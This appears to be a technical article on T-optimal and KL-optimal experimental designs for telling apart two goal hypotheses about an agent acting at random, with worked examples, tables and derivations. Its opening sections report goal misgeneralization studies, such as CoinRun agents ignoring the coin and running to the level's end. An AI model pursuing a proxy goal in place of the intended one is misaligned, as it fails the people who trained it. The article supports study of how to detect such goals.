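# T-optimal and KL-optimal test designs for telling apart two goal hypotheses about an agent that acts at random

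## Choosing tests when two goals predict random actions

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with how best to use a limited number of observations. Much of it deals with estimating parameters in a model that the experimenter already accepts. Another part, model discrimination, starts with two competing models of the same process and looks for experimental conditions under which the experimenter can tell from the data which model is right. T-optimality and KL-optimality are two rules for choosing those conditions. Statisticians have applied such rules to enzyme kinetics and clinical trials, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the subject. The process can also be the behavior of an agent (here, a program that chooses actions in an environment, often after training by trial and reward), and the two models can be two hypotheses about the agent's goal.

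### Two goals, one behavior

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had required the same behavior and earned the same reward, so nobody could have told from the training runs which goal an agent had learned.

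Later papers have built on that experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and fixed this particular case by scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, after which agents found coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, had an adversary pick the training levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. This made the wrong goal less common but did not eliminate it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from an agent's training history which objects it would later favor.

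All of this work depends on scenarios in which the candidate goals predict different behavior. For agents that act optimally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a level fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the true one if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level with the coin at the right-hand end fails to distinguish "move right" from "get the coin", but one with the coin behind the agent does distinguish them. A level that distinguishes one pair of goals may not distinguish another. Moving the coin, for instance, doesn't distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall". To distinguish those, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached such a wall, it went through and kept moving right.

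Evidence is rarely that clean. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving aside those where the red line lay in its path. An observer who watched only one run would therefore have had about a one in nine chance of seeing the agent do the opposite of what it usually does. Language models that act as agents are random by construction, since their operators normally sample from a distribution over outputs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through grid mazes to a goal square. In mazes with a key that opened nothing, the model picked the key up in 17% of runs. Someone who saw only one of those pickups might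 think the model had a taste for keys, though the rate over many runs suggests a mild distraction.

When an agent sometimes takes the worse action, no single action can rule out either goal, because both could have produced it. The experimenter has to compare how probable the action was under each goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a setting without this randomness. There, an experimenter chooses the environments in which to watch an agent, in order to work out its reward function. The agent always acts optimally, so each observed policy rules out every reward function under which that policy would be a mistake, and a few experiments in well-chosen environments are enough.

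### From a goal to action probabilities

To weigh goals in this way, each must first supply a probability for every action. The usual route goes through a reward function that expresses the goal. Reward gives each action a value Q(x,a): the total reward, with later reward discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation x and acts as well as possible from then on. The softmax rule then turns values into probabilities:

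P(a|x) = exp(βQ(x,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(x,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent in x. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a form of noisy optimality: the agent takes every action with positive probability, but it takes high-valued actions more often than low-valued ones.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the action probabilities depend on differences in value. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a coin close by on its left and the end of the level farther away on its right. If it wants the coin, going left has value 2 and going right has value 0. If it wants to reach the end of the level, going left has value 0 and going right has value 1. The softmax rule then gives the following probabilities of stepping left.

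| β | P(left) if the agent wants the coin | P(left) if it wants the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.047 |

At β = 0 the agent chooses both actions with equal probability whatever its goal, so no test can reveal that goal. At β = 3 it almost never errs. Only differences in value matter, so adding 5 to both values changes nothing. Doubling all the values while halving β also changes nothing, as Xu and Ji (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, which uses the same rule to measure how consistently people choose good moves in puzzles and games. "β is 1" therefore means little without a fixed scale for the values.

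Real agents may not follow the softmax rule exactly. Brown and Young put trained agents in mazes with two objects and ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects. They gave each object a single score, so that the difference between two scores determined the odds of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to part of the data correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is good evidence for a stable ranking of objects, but weaker evidence for the exact softmax curve, since a quite different curve could predict the same winners. Arghal and colleagues found that their model's actions became more variable, and further from optimal, as mazes grew larger and more cluttered. Smaller differences in value far from the goal might explain some of this, but it could equally mean that a single β does not fit both easy and hard scenarios. They also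 warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error about how the agent discounts the future, or about how its environment responds to actions, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

A goal hypothesis is a claim about what the agent pursues, expressed as a probability for each action in each scenario. The two hypotheses for the corridor are the coin hypothesis and the right-end hypothesis.

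### Budgets, likelihoods and divergence

A test, which statisticians call an experimental condition, is one scenario in which somebody observes the agent's action. The response is what the observer records. In the corridor, the response is left or right. Brown and Young recorded which of two objects the agent reached first, with a third category for runs that timed out before it reached either.

A design, written ξ, gives each test a share of the total number of observations. The tests with a positive share are its support. With 100 runs and two tests, an exact design must assign whole numbers of runs, such as 33 and 67, while a continuous design may use any shares that sum to one, such as 1/3 and 2/3. Tommasi (2024), in *Optimal design of experiments for model discrimination*, defines both kinds and states the T- and KL-criteria for continuous designs. Continuous shares are easier to optimize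 because they can change smoothly. Rounding them at the end makes little difference when there are many runs, but matters more when there are only a few.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the observed actions. If the runs are independent, this is a product with one factor per run. The likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's, and its logarithm is then a sum with one term per run, so each run can be thought of as adding or removing evidence. Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets*, treat the sign of the log-likelihood ratio as the natural basis for deciding between two models, after fitting each model's free parameters to the data.

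In the corridor with β = 1, a step to the left adds ln(0.881/0.269) = 1.186 to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the coin hypothesis, which multiplies its odds by about 3.3. A step to the right adds ln(0.119/0.731) = −1.814, which divides them by about 6. An agent that wants the coin will still take that misleading step 12% of the time. If it goes left in eight runs out of ten, the log-likelihood ratio is 8 × 1.186 − 2 × 1.814 = 5.86, which multiplies the odds by about 350, far more than any single step could.

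The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average amount of evidence to expect from one run. For a test x it is

KL(P₁, P₂) = Σ_a P₁(a|x) ln[P₁(a|x)/P₂(a|x)],

the mean log-likelihood ratio of P₁ against P₂ when P₁ generates the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the coin hypothesis is true, the corridor yields

0.881 × 1.186 − 0.119 × 1.814 = 0.829 nats per run.

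The divergence is zero when the two hypotheses agree on the probability of every action, and positive otherwise. It also depends on which hypothesis is taken as true. If the agent wants the right-hand end, the average evidence for that goal is 0.731 × 1.814 − 0.269 × 1.186 = 1.007 nats, compared with 0.829 nats for the other goal if the agent wants that instead. Both figures fall quickly as the agent acts more randomly. At β = 0.5 the second falls to 0.257 nats, so the experimenter needs about three times as many runs for the same expected evidence.

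A single test can provide very little evidence. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Treating those percentages as two hypotheses about a response that is either "coin" or "no coin" gives a divergence of 0.0027 nats from the standard agent to the baseline. The expected log-likelihood ratio would correspond to odds of 20 to 1 only after about 1,100 levels. The divergence is so small partly because the response records only whether the agent got the coin. The agent ran on past the coin and in one level stood jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. That behavior is far more informative than whether the agent happened to touch the coin on the way.

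### The best test depends on the answer

The divergence depends on which hypothesis comes first, so an experimenter has to choose an order before computing it for every available test and running the test with the largest value. A second corridor, which mirrors the values of the first, shows the effect of this choice. The coin is now farther away, so going left has value 1 for an agent that wants it, and the end of the level is close, so going right has value 2 for an agent that wants to reach it. With β still at 1, the expected evidence for the true hypothesis, in nats per run, is as follows.

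| True hypothesis | Coin near, end far | Coin far, end near |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.829 | 1.007 |
| Right end | 1.007 | 0.829 |

If the agent wants the coin, the corridor with the distant coin is the better test. The agent steps left there only 73% of the time, but it would do so just 12% of the time if it wanted the right-hand end, so each step left is strong evidence for the coin. If the agent wants the right-hand end, the other corridor is better, because a step right there is strong evidence for that goal. Choosing the best test therefore requires knowing the goal, which is what the test is meant to find out. An optimal discriminating design typically requires knowing in advance both which model is true and what its parameter values are, which Harman and Müller call the crucial problem of the field.

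The assumed parameter values can also make the two goals look distinguishable when they aren't. In the training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, and the values are still 2 for the coin and 1 for the right-hand end. At β = 1, the coin hypothesis gives a step to the right a probability of 0.881 and the right-end hypothesis gives it 0.731, an apparent difference of 0.067 nats per run. But if β is 2 in the right-end hypothesis, its probability is also 0.881, so the difference came only from a guess about how random the agent is. In the corridors, the two goals favor opposite directions, and no positive β can make an agent that wants the right-hand end prefer the left.

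The best design for estimating a parameter in a nonlinear model also depends on the parameter's unknown value, as *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explains. A common answer is to guess the value and optimize the design for that guess. This produces a locally optimal design, which is optimal only if the guess is correct. In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues surveyed 25 years of attempts to improve on this approach for these models, which can describe discrete responses, and judged the problem still largely unresolved.

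Both criteria therefore require substantial assumptions at the design stage. T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, assumes that one hypothesis is true and fixes its parameters at nominal values. For each design, the rival hypothesis's parameters are chosen to match the first hypothesis's predictions as closely as possible, and the criterion selects the design with the largest remaining mean squared gap between the predicted mean responses. KL-optimality, which López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir published in 2007, uses the same procedure but measures the gap by KL divergence, so it also covers responses that a mean does not describe, such as a choice among several actions.

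## T-optimality and the best-fitting rival

Atkinson and Fedorov worked with regression models, which predict the average of a numerical response, such as the number of seconds an agent takes to finish a level. The response in test x is a mean η(x,θ), where θ denotes the model's parameters, plus a random error. The errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and the same variance σ² in every test. The model assumed to be true has its parameters fixed at nominal values, so its mean η₁(x) is known for each test. The rival's mean η₂(x,θ₂) depends on its free parameters θ₂.

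An older method uses the data collected so far instead of nominal values. According to *Robust Discrimination Designs*, Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 fitting both models to the existing observations and then making the next observation where the two fitted means differ most. Atkinson and Fedorov's method produces the whole design before the first observation. In *Computational Aspects of Discrimination between Models of Dynamic Systems*, Kuczewski (2006) admits that treating one model as true and fully known may seem abstract, but he follows Atkinson and Fedorov in arguing that the designs are useful even when nobody knows the true model or its parameters, and that a preliminary experiment can supply the nominal values.

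### Fitting the rival before comparing designs

The T-criterion gives each design ξ the value

T(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ_x ξ(x)[η₁(x) − η₂(x,θ₂)]².

The first of the calculation's two steps finds the rival's best fit for a given design. For any θ₂, the experimenter squares the gap between the two means in each test and averages the squares, weighting each test by its share of the observations. The best fit is the θ₂ that makes this average smallest. This step uses no data. Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, describe it as fitting the rival to error-free observations from the true model. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, stress that the resulting θ₂ gives the rival's best approximation to the assumed-true model and is not an estimate.

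The second step picks the design with the largest T(ξ), under which the best-fitting version of the rival fits worst. The best fit changes with the design because the shares determine how much weight each gap gets, so the experimenter has to repeat the first step for each design.

Without the minimum, the criterion would count differences that refitting the rival would remove. Suppose that η₁(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and that the rival is a straight line a + bx. If the line were fixed at a = b = 0, the gap would be largest at the two ends, and the best design would put all the observations there. But the line with a = 1 and b = 0 fits both ends exactly, so this design can't provide evidence against a straight line, and its T-value is zero. If half of the observations go to x = 0 and a quarter to each end, the best-fitting line has a = 1/2 and b = 0. It differs from η₁ by 1/2 at all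 three points, so T = 1/4, the largest value any design can reach.

De Boi and Van Soom simulated this case in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?* (2026). With all 40 observations at the two ends, a standard check of the residuals rejected the straight line no more often than its false-alarm rate, however strong the curvature. Moving four of the observations to the center made the curvature detectable. If the other 36 are split evenly between the ends, T is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, an efficiency of 36%.

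Refitting can remove a difference between goals in the same way, as doubling β in the right-end hypothesis did for the training levels.

### Why a larger T gives a more powerful F test

For linear models, T(ξ) determines how likely the analyst is to reject a wrong rival. A model is linear in this sense if its mean is a sum of known functions of x, each multiplied by an unknown parameter, so a quadratic counts as linear. Suppose that the rival is a special case of a larger model, obtained by setting s of the larger model's parameters to zero. Statisticians say that the two models are nested, and they usually compare them with an F test, which is a decision rule for data already in hand and not a test in the sense of a scenario. They fit both models to the n observations by least squares. The larger model, with m₁ parameters, leaves a residual sum of squares R₁, and the rival leaves R₂. The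 statistic is

F = [(R₂ − R₁)/s] / [R₁/(n − m₁)].

A large F means that the extra parameters reduced the misfit by more than chance would explain, and the analyst then rejects the rival.

The observations consist of true means plus errors. On average, the errors contribute sσ² to R₂ − R₁ whichever model is true. If the rival is true, the means contribute nothing, because both models can fit them exactly. If the larger model is true and has the mean η₁, it can still fit the means exactly, but the rival leaves a misfit of

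min over θ₂ of Σ_i [η₁(x_i) − η₂(x_i,θ₂)]² = nT(ξ),

where i runs over the n observations. The equality holds because nξ(x) of them come from test x. The average of R₂ − R₁ is therefore sσ² + nT(ξ).

Dividing the second term by σ² gives the noncentrality parameter, λ = nT(ξ)/σ², which measures how far the distribution of F shifts when the rival is false. The power of the F test, the probability that it rejects a false rival, rises with λ. *Response surface designs for the detection of model inadequacy* (1975) notes this for the closely related lack-of-fit test. For a given number of observations, a T-optimal design therefore maximizes the F test's power if the nominal values are correct. Halving T doubles the number of observations needed for the same λ.

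With one extra parameter and a known σ, a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate reaches 80% power when λ is about 7.85. In the example of x² against a straight line with σ = 1, the T-optimal design needs about 32 observations to reach that power. The design with a tenth of its observations at the center needs about 88, and the design with none at the center can't reach it with any number of observations.

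A simulation by Dette and colleagues shows how much the choice of design matters for an ordinary experiment. They compared two ways of dividing 48 observations to test whether a curve was a straight line or a cubic, with σ = 1. One design put 12 observations at each of four equally spaced points. The T-optimal design put 8 at each end of the interval from −1 to 1 and 16 at each of −1/2 and 1/2. When the cubic term had the coefficient 2, the F test rejected the straight line in 89.6% of the simulated experiments with the T-optimal design (λ = 12) and in 63.8% with the equally spaced one (λ = 7.6).

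For nonlinear models, the link between T-optimality and power is only approximate. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, derive it for nested models whose extra parameters shrink toward zero in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations, n, grows. In that limit, a T-optimal design maximizes the power of the likelihood ratio test. If neither model is a special case of the other, T still measures how badly the rival fits, but it can no longer be interpreted in terms of power.

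### A known quadratic against an unknown constant

Atkinson and Fedorov's own example set a quadratic against a constant, and it can be solved by hand. Suppose that x is the position of a coin in a level, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and that the response is the time an agent takes to finish. An agent that ignores the coin takes the same average time wherever the coin is, so the right-end hypothesis predicts a constant θ, whose value nobody knows. Suppose also that the coin hypothesis, which the experimenter assumes to be true, predicts a mean of

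η₁(x) = 10 + x + x² seconds.

Setting the derivative of Σ_x ξ(x)[η₁(x) − θ]² with respect to θ to zero gives the minimizing constant, θ = Σ_x ξ(x)η₁(x), which is the average of the quadratic under the design. T(ξ) is the value of the sum at this θ, so it is the variance of η₁(x) when x is drawn with probability ξ(x).

The second step is to maximize this variance. Over the interval, the quadratic ranges from 9.75 at x = −0.5 to 12 at x = 1, so every value lies within 1.125 of the midpoint, 10.875. The variance cannot exceed the average squared distance from any fixed number, including the midpoint, so it is at most 1.125² ≈ 1.266. It reaches this bound only if every observation lies at the minimum or the maximum and their average equals the midpoint. The T-optimal design therefore puts half the runs at x = −0.5 and half at x = 1.

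| Design | Best-fitting constant | T(ξ) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −0.5, half at 1 | 10.875 | 1.266 | 100% |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 11 | 1.000 | 79% |
| A third each at −1, 0 and 1 | 10.667 | 0.889 | 70% |
| A fifth each at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 | 10.5 | 0.675 | 53% |
| All at 1 | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The last design, which uses only the test in which the coin hypothesis predicts the longest time, is useless because the rival can match any single mean. Evidence against a constant mean comes from contrasts between tests, and spreading the runs over intermediate positions weakens the contrast. The two points in the optimal design depend on the nominal coefficients of the quadratic.

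Runs at only two positions, though, are too few to estimate all three coefficients of a quadratic. The usual F test of a constant against an arbitrary quadratic is therefore impossible, although the design maximizes that test's noncentrality parameter. Dette and Titoff show that this difficulty is typical of T-optimal designs for nested models. In their simulations, they avoided it by moving 2% of the observations to an additional point.

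They also show that when the rival is linear, a design is T-optimal exactly when it gives the most precise estimate of the coefficient c in the rival plus cη₁(x). This suggests a different test for the example, fitting θ + cη₁(x) and checking whether c is zero, which needs only two positions. If the times vary with a known standard deviation of 2 seconds, this test reaches 80% power with about 25 runs of the T-optimal design, compared with about 47 runs spread over five positions. It is narrower than testing whether some quadratic would fit better than a constant. If c is clearly different from zero, the constant is wrong, but a straight line through the two average times would fit just as well as the quadratic.

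### How T-optimality compares with Ds-optimality

Ds-optimality is an older criterion for nested models, used to estimate the s extra parameters, δ, precisely. Their information matrix, A(ξ), measures how precisely the design ξ determines them when the shared parameters must also be estimated. The Ds-criterion maximizes the determinant of A(ξ), which makes the joint confidence region for δ as small as possible. For linear models, as Atkinson and Bogacka explain, the T-criterion maximizes δᵀA(ξ)δ, so it concentrates on the particular δ given by the nominal values.

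When the models differ by one parameter, A is a single number and the T-criterion becomes δ²A. The factor δ² doesn't affect which design is best, so the T- and Ds-criteria agree. For a quadratic against a straight line, the optimal design puts a quarter of the observations at each end and half at the center, whatever the coefficients. A quadratic has two more parameters than a constant, and for that comparison the optimal designs differ. The Ds-optimal design puts a third of the observations at each end and a third at the center. Its T-efficiency in the coin example is 70%, but it doesn't depend on a guess about the coefficients, and its three points are enough to fit the whole quadratic.

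Which design detects a difference better depends on how the true curve differs from the simpler model. Dette and Titoff simulated F tests of a straight line against a cubic with 50 observations. Their T-optimal designs assumed a curve with a cubic term and no quadratic term. When the true curve matched that assumption, one of the T-optimal designs did best. When it had a quadratic term and no cubic term, the Ds-optimal design always had more power. In a second set of simulations, which compared one exponential curve with a sum of two, the T-optimal design often had more power, but its parameter estimates were worse, in many cases with at least twice the mean squared error.

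In nonlinear models the two criteria can differ even with a single extra parameter. Atkinson and Bogacka studied the speed of an enzyme reaction at different concentrations of the substance the enzyme acts on and of an inhibitor that slows the reaction. They wanted to test whether two constants describing the inhibition were equal, which they expressed as δ = 0. The Ds-optimal design had a T-efficiency of 99.5% at δ = 0.1 and 88% at δ = 0.45. A conventional grid of 121 concentration pairs had a T-efficiency of only 1.1% to 3.4%. The grid would need roughly 30 to 90 times as many observations as the T-optimal design to reach the same noncentrality, mainly because almost all of its points lay at inhibitor concentrations where the two models hardly differ.

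Ds-optimality requires one model to be a special case of the other, which is its main limitation for hypotheses about goals. The coin hypothesis, for example, is not the right-end hypothesis with some parameter set to zero. T-optimality doesn't require the models to be nested in this way.

### The rival as an approximation

Dette and Titoff connect T-optimality with a classical problem in mathematics. A best uniform approximation to a curve is the member of some family of curves whose largest distance from it is smallest. If the rival's best fit under the T-optimal design is unique, then

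max over ξ of T(ξ) = min over θ₂ of max over x of [η₁(x) − η₂(x,θ₂)]².

The left side cannot be larger than the right, because an average of squared gaps never exceeds the largest of them. The two sides are equal because, under the optimal design, the gap is the same size in every test in the support and no larger anywhere else. The equivalence theorem makes this condition precise. The experimenter can therefore find the rival's best uniform approximation first, then look for the design among the tests where the gap is largest. In the coin example, the best constant approximation to the quadratic is the midpoint, 10.875 seconds, and the gap is largest at x = −0.5 and x = 1.

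There may be more such tests than the design needs, and then the optimal design is not unique. For the curve 1 + x + x³ between −1 and 1, the best straight line is 1 + 1.75x. The difference, x³ − 0.75x, reaches a size of 1/4 at four points: −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1. Dette and Titoff show that every design with the shares

p − 1/6, p, 2/3 − p and 1/2 − p

at these points, in that order, is T-optimal for any p between 1/6 and 1/2. Every one of them has T = 1/16.

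These designs are equally good by the T-criterion but not for other purposes. With p = 1/6 there are no observations at −1, and the remaining three points are too few to fit a cubic. With p = 1/3 the shares are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, as in the 48-observation simulation. Dette and Titoff compared the two designs after adding a few observations at −1 to the first. The mean squared error of the estimated quadratic coefficient was 0.0545 with the first design and 0.0160 with the second. Checking whether the optimal design is unique is therefore useful, because an experimenter with a choice can take the design that is cheapest or most useful for estimation. Dette and colleagues later found all the T-optimal designs for telling a polynomial of degree n from one of degree n − 2 when the larger polynomial has no term in xⁿ⁻¹. There is always a family of optimal designs in that case, but the optimal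 design is unique when the larger polynomial has such a term.

### Two recent uses

De Boi and Van Soom apply a similar calculation to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Engineers often use them in place of expensive measurements or simulations. Before any response is measured, the method computes a noncentrality parameter for a specified departure from the model, which shows whether the chosen inputs could reveal that departure. Unlike the T-criterion, this calculation penalizes refitting, because the prior distribution makes some functions improbable. With all inputs at the two ends of an interval, such a model can reject a straight line if the curvature is very large, but only because the line that fits the two ends has an improbable intercept. As measurements become more precise, this kind of evidence stays bounded, while evidence from a departure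 that no refitting can match grows without limit.

In one simulation, the next observation had to help detect a narrow bump in a function. Choosing its location by predicted power raised the probability of detection from 0.48 to 0.72. Choosing the location where the model's predictions were most uncertain, a common rule, raised it only to 0.51. The first rule had an advantage because it used the bump's true location, much as T-optimality uses a fully specified true model.

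In *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026) designed a signal that varies over time instead of a set of separate tests. They studied competing models of opsins, proteins that produce an electric current in response to light. Their algorithm fits two models to the existing data, then designs the light signal that maximizes the squared difference between the predicted currents minus a penalty for unrealistic signals. It applies that signal to the cells and fits both models again. The method distinguished between models in simulations and in a laboratory experiment.

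This is closer to Hunter and Reiner's procedure than to the T-criterion, since both models keep their fitted parameters while the algorithm designs the signal. The signal may therefore rely on a difference between the models that disappears at the next fit, and this becomes clear only after the experiment has been run. However, the algorithm doesn't need reliable nominal values at the start, and Pagnier and colleagues didn't have any.

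### Where actions break the assumptions

An agent's finishing time might roughly satisfy the assumptions behind the T-criterion. Its choice of action generally doesn't, for the following reasons.

- T-optimality compares means, but actions are categories. If someone codes left as −1, jump as 0 and right as 1, an agent that always jumps has the same mean as one that goes left or right with equal probability. T is then zero, although a single run would tell the two agents apart.
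- The error variance must be the same in every test. A response with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability p, has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. The T-criterion treats 0.50 against 0.59 and 0.90 against 0.99 as equally different, since the gap is 0.09 in both cases. If the first probability in each pair is the true one, the KL divergence is 0.016 nats in the first case and 0.144 in the second.
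- Normal errors can take any value, whereas an action is one of a few possibilities. With many runs the normal distribution may still be a good approximation for the frequency of a common action, but it is a poor one for an action that the agent almost never takes.
- The exact link with the F test requires models that are linear in their parameters. Softmax probabilities are not linear in β.
- The observations must be independent. Separate runs can meet this condition, but successive actions in the same run usually don't, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

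## KL-optimality and responses of any distribution

In many experiments on agents, the response is yes or no, such as whether the agent collects the coin. The mean of such a response is the probability of a yes, so an experimenter could still apply T-optimality and square the difference between the two hypotheses' probabilities. But equal squared differences can correspond to very different amounts of evidence.

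The earlier pairs, 0.50 against 0.59 and 0.90 against 0.99, have the same squared difference, 0.0081, but their divergences are 0.016 and 0.144 nats. The expected log-likelihood ratio therefore corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 after about 182 runs of the first test, but only 21 of the second. The second test needs fewer runs because its misses are strong evidence. A miss has a probability of 0.10 under the assumed-true hypothesis and 0.01 under the rival, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the assumed-true hypothesis by ten, while each collected coin divides them by only 1.1.

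Choosing by squared error can also lead to the worse test. If the rival's probability in the first test were 0.62 instead of 0.59, the squared difference there would be 0.0144, and that test would rank higher under T-optimality. But it would yield 0.030 nats per run, about a fifth of what the other test yields.

When two probabilities p and q are close, the KL divergence is approximately (p − q)²/[2q(1 − q)], so dividing the squared difference by the variance, q(1 − q), partly fixes the problem. For 0.50 against 0.59, the approximation gives 0.017 nats, which is nearly right. For 0.90 against 0.99, the correct figure is 0.144 nats, but the approximation gives 0.41 with the rival's variance and 0.045 with the variance under the hypothesis assumed to be true. Near 0 and 1, neither variance gives a good approximation, so the experimenter needs to calculate the divergence itself.

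### Two earlier repairs

Statisticians had extended T-optimality in two ways before 2007. Uciński and Bogacka extended it to normal responses whose variance changes from test to test. In the simplest case, both models give the same known variance v(x), and the criterion averages [η₁(x) − η₂(x,θ₂)]²/v(x) instead of the plain squared difference. Suppose the finishing times predicted by two hypotheses differ by 3 seconds in a long level and by 2 seconds in a short one, and the times have standard deviations of 6 and 2 seconds respectively. The squared differences are 9 and 4, so T-optimality favors the long level. Dividing them by the variances, 36 and 4, gives 0.25 and 1, so the short level is four times as informative.

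The variances may also differ between the models. Dette, Guchenko and Melas (2015), in *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs*, write out the contribution of each test in that case. Up to a constant factor, it is

(η₁ − η₂)²/v₂ + v₁/v₂ − 1 − ln(v₁/v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances under the assumed-true model and the rival. The last three terms add up to zero if the variances are equal and to something positive otherwise. Two hypotheses can therefore predict the same average finishing time and still be distinguishable, because one of them predicts more erratic times. T-optimality gives every such test a value of zero.

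Ponce de Leon and Atkinson handled yes-or-no data and, more broadly, generalized linear models. In these models some function of the mean, known as the link function, is linear in the parameters. Logistic regression for yes-or-no data and Poisson regression for counts are the familiar examples. Monteiro Ponce de Leon (1993), in *Optimum experimental design for model discrimination and generalized linear models*, a thesis that Atkinson supervised, starts from the deviance, which plays the part for these models that the residual sum of squares plays in ordinary regression. The experimenter computes the assumed-true model's probability π₁(x) for every test, treats these probabilities as if they were data, and fits the rival to them. The design should make the remaining deviance as large as possible. For yes-or-no data this means maximizing

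min over θ₂ of Σ_x ξ(x){π₁ ln(π₁/π₂) + (1 − π₁) ln[(1 − π₁)/(1 − π₂)]},

where π₂ is the rival's probability, which depends on x and θ₂. The expression in braces is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions.

One example in the thesis compares two S-shaped curves for the probability of a yes. The assumed-true model has a complementary log-log link, P = 1 − exp(−exp(0.5 + x)), where the intercept of 0.5 and slope of 1 are nominal values. The rival is a probit curve, P = Φ(a + bx), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and a and b are free. The first curve leaves 0 slowly and approaches 1 quickly, whereas a probit curve is symmetric. The optimal design has three tests, and the rival fits best under this design when a ≈ 0.93 and b ≈ 0.81.

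| x | Share of observations | Assumed-true probability | Rival's probability | Squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.048 | 0.385 | 0.0105 | 0.0008 | 0.00009 | 0.017 |
| −1.076 | 0.240 | 0.430 | 0.523 | 0.0086 | 0.017 |
| 1.171 | 0.375 | 0.995 | 0.969 | 0.0007 | 0.017 |

All three tests are equally informative, although their squared differences vary by a factor of about 90. The first test would look nearly worthless by squared error, yet it receives the largest share of the observations. Even with the best possible design, the curves are hard to tell apart, because the expected log-likelihood ratio takes about 174 observations to reach the equivalent of 20 to 1 odds.

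The first test also shows a weakness of the criterion. The test's value depends on the rival model's prediction that a yes happens less than once in a thousand observations. If something unrelated to either model, such as a recording error, turned 1% of the no responses into yes responses, the two probabilities would become 0.020 and 0.011, and the divergence would fall from 0.017 to 0.003 nats. Anyone who gives 39% of the observations to such a test needs good reason to trust both models' predictions about rare events.

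Replacing the rival probit model with a logistic one changes the design considerably. Monteiro Ponce de Leon again found three optimal tests, at points where the assumed-true probability is 0.04, 0.60 and 0.998, with shares of 0.26, 0.21 and 0.53. He used different nominal values in this example, but they didn't cause the change, because both models contain a linear function of x and x can take any value. The nominal values therefore only determine where on the x-axis these probabilities occur.

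### The KL-criterion

The deviance method requires both models to belong to the same class, for example two models for yes-or-no data or two for counts. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007), in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non-normal models*, removed that restriction. Let f₁(y|x) be the probability, or the probability density, that the assumed-true model gives to response y in test x, and let f₂(y|x,θ₂) be the rival's. The KL-criterion gives each design the value

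I(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ_x ξ(x) KL(f₁(·|x), f₂(·|x,θ₂)),

and a KL-optimal design has the largest value. The assumed-true model comes first in the divergence, and reversing the order generally gives a different criterion.

The formula follows from the log-likelihood ratio. Suppose that an experimenter makes n independent observations according to the design ξ. For a given θ₂, the log-likelihood ratio is the sum over all observations of

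ln f₁(y_i|x_i) − ln f₂(y_i|x_i,θ₂).

If the assumed-true model is correct, this term's average in test x is the KL divergence there. The design puts nξ(x) observations in test x, so the expected total is n Σ_x ξ(x) KL(f₁(·|x), f₂(·|x,θ₂)). The rival's best fit is the θ₂ that minimizes this total. Dividing the minimum by n gives I(ξ), the expected evidence per observation against the hardest version of the rival to refute.

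Only the second term in the log-likelihood ratio involves θ₂. Minimizing the average divergence is therefore the same as maximizing the rival's average log-likelihood when the assumed-true model generates the data, as Aletti, May and Tommasi (2014) point out in *KL-optimum designs*. This amounts to fitting the rival by maximum likelihood to unlimited data from the assumed-true model. In a real experiment, the analyst fits the rival to a finite sample, including its noise, so the log-likelihood ratio is on average somewhat smaller than nI(ξ). The shortfall usually stops growing as n increases, so it matters mainly in small experiments.

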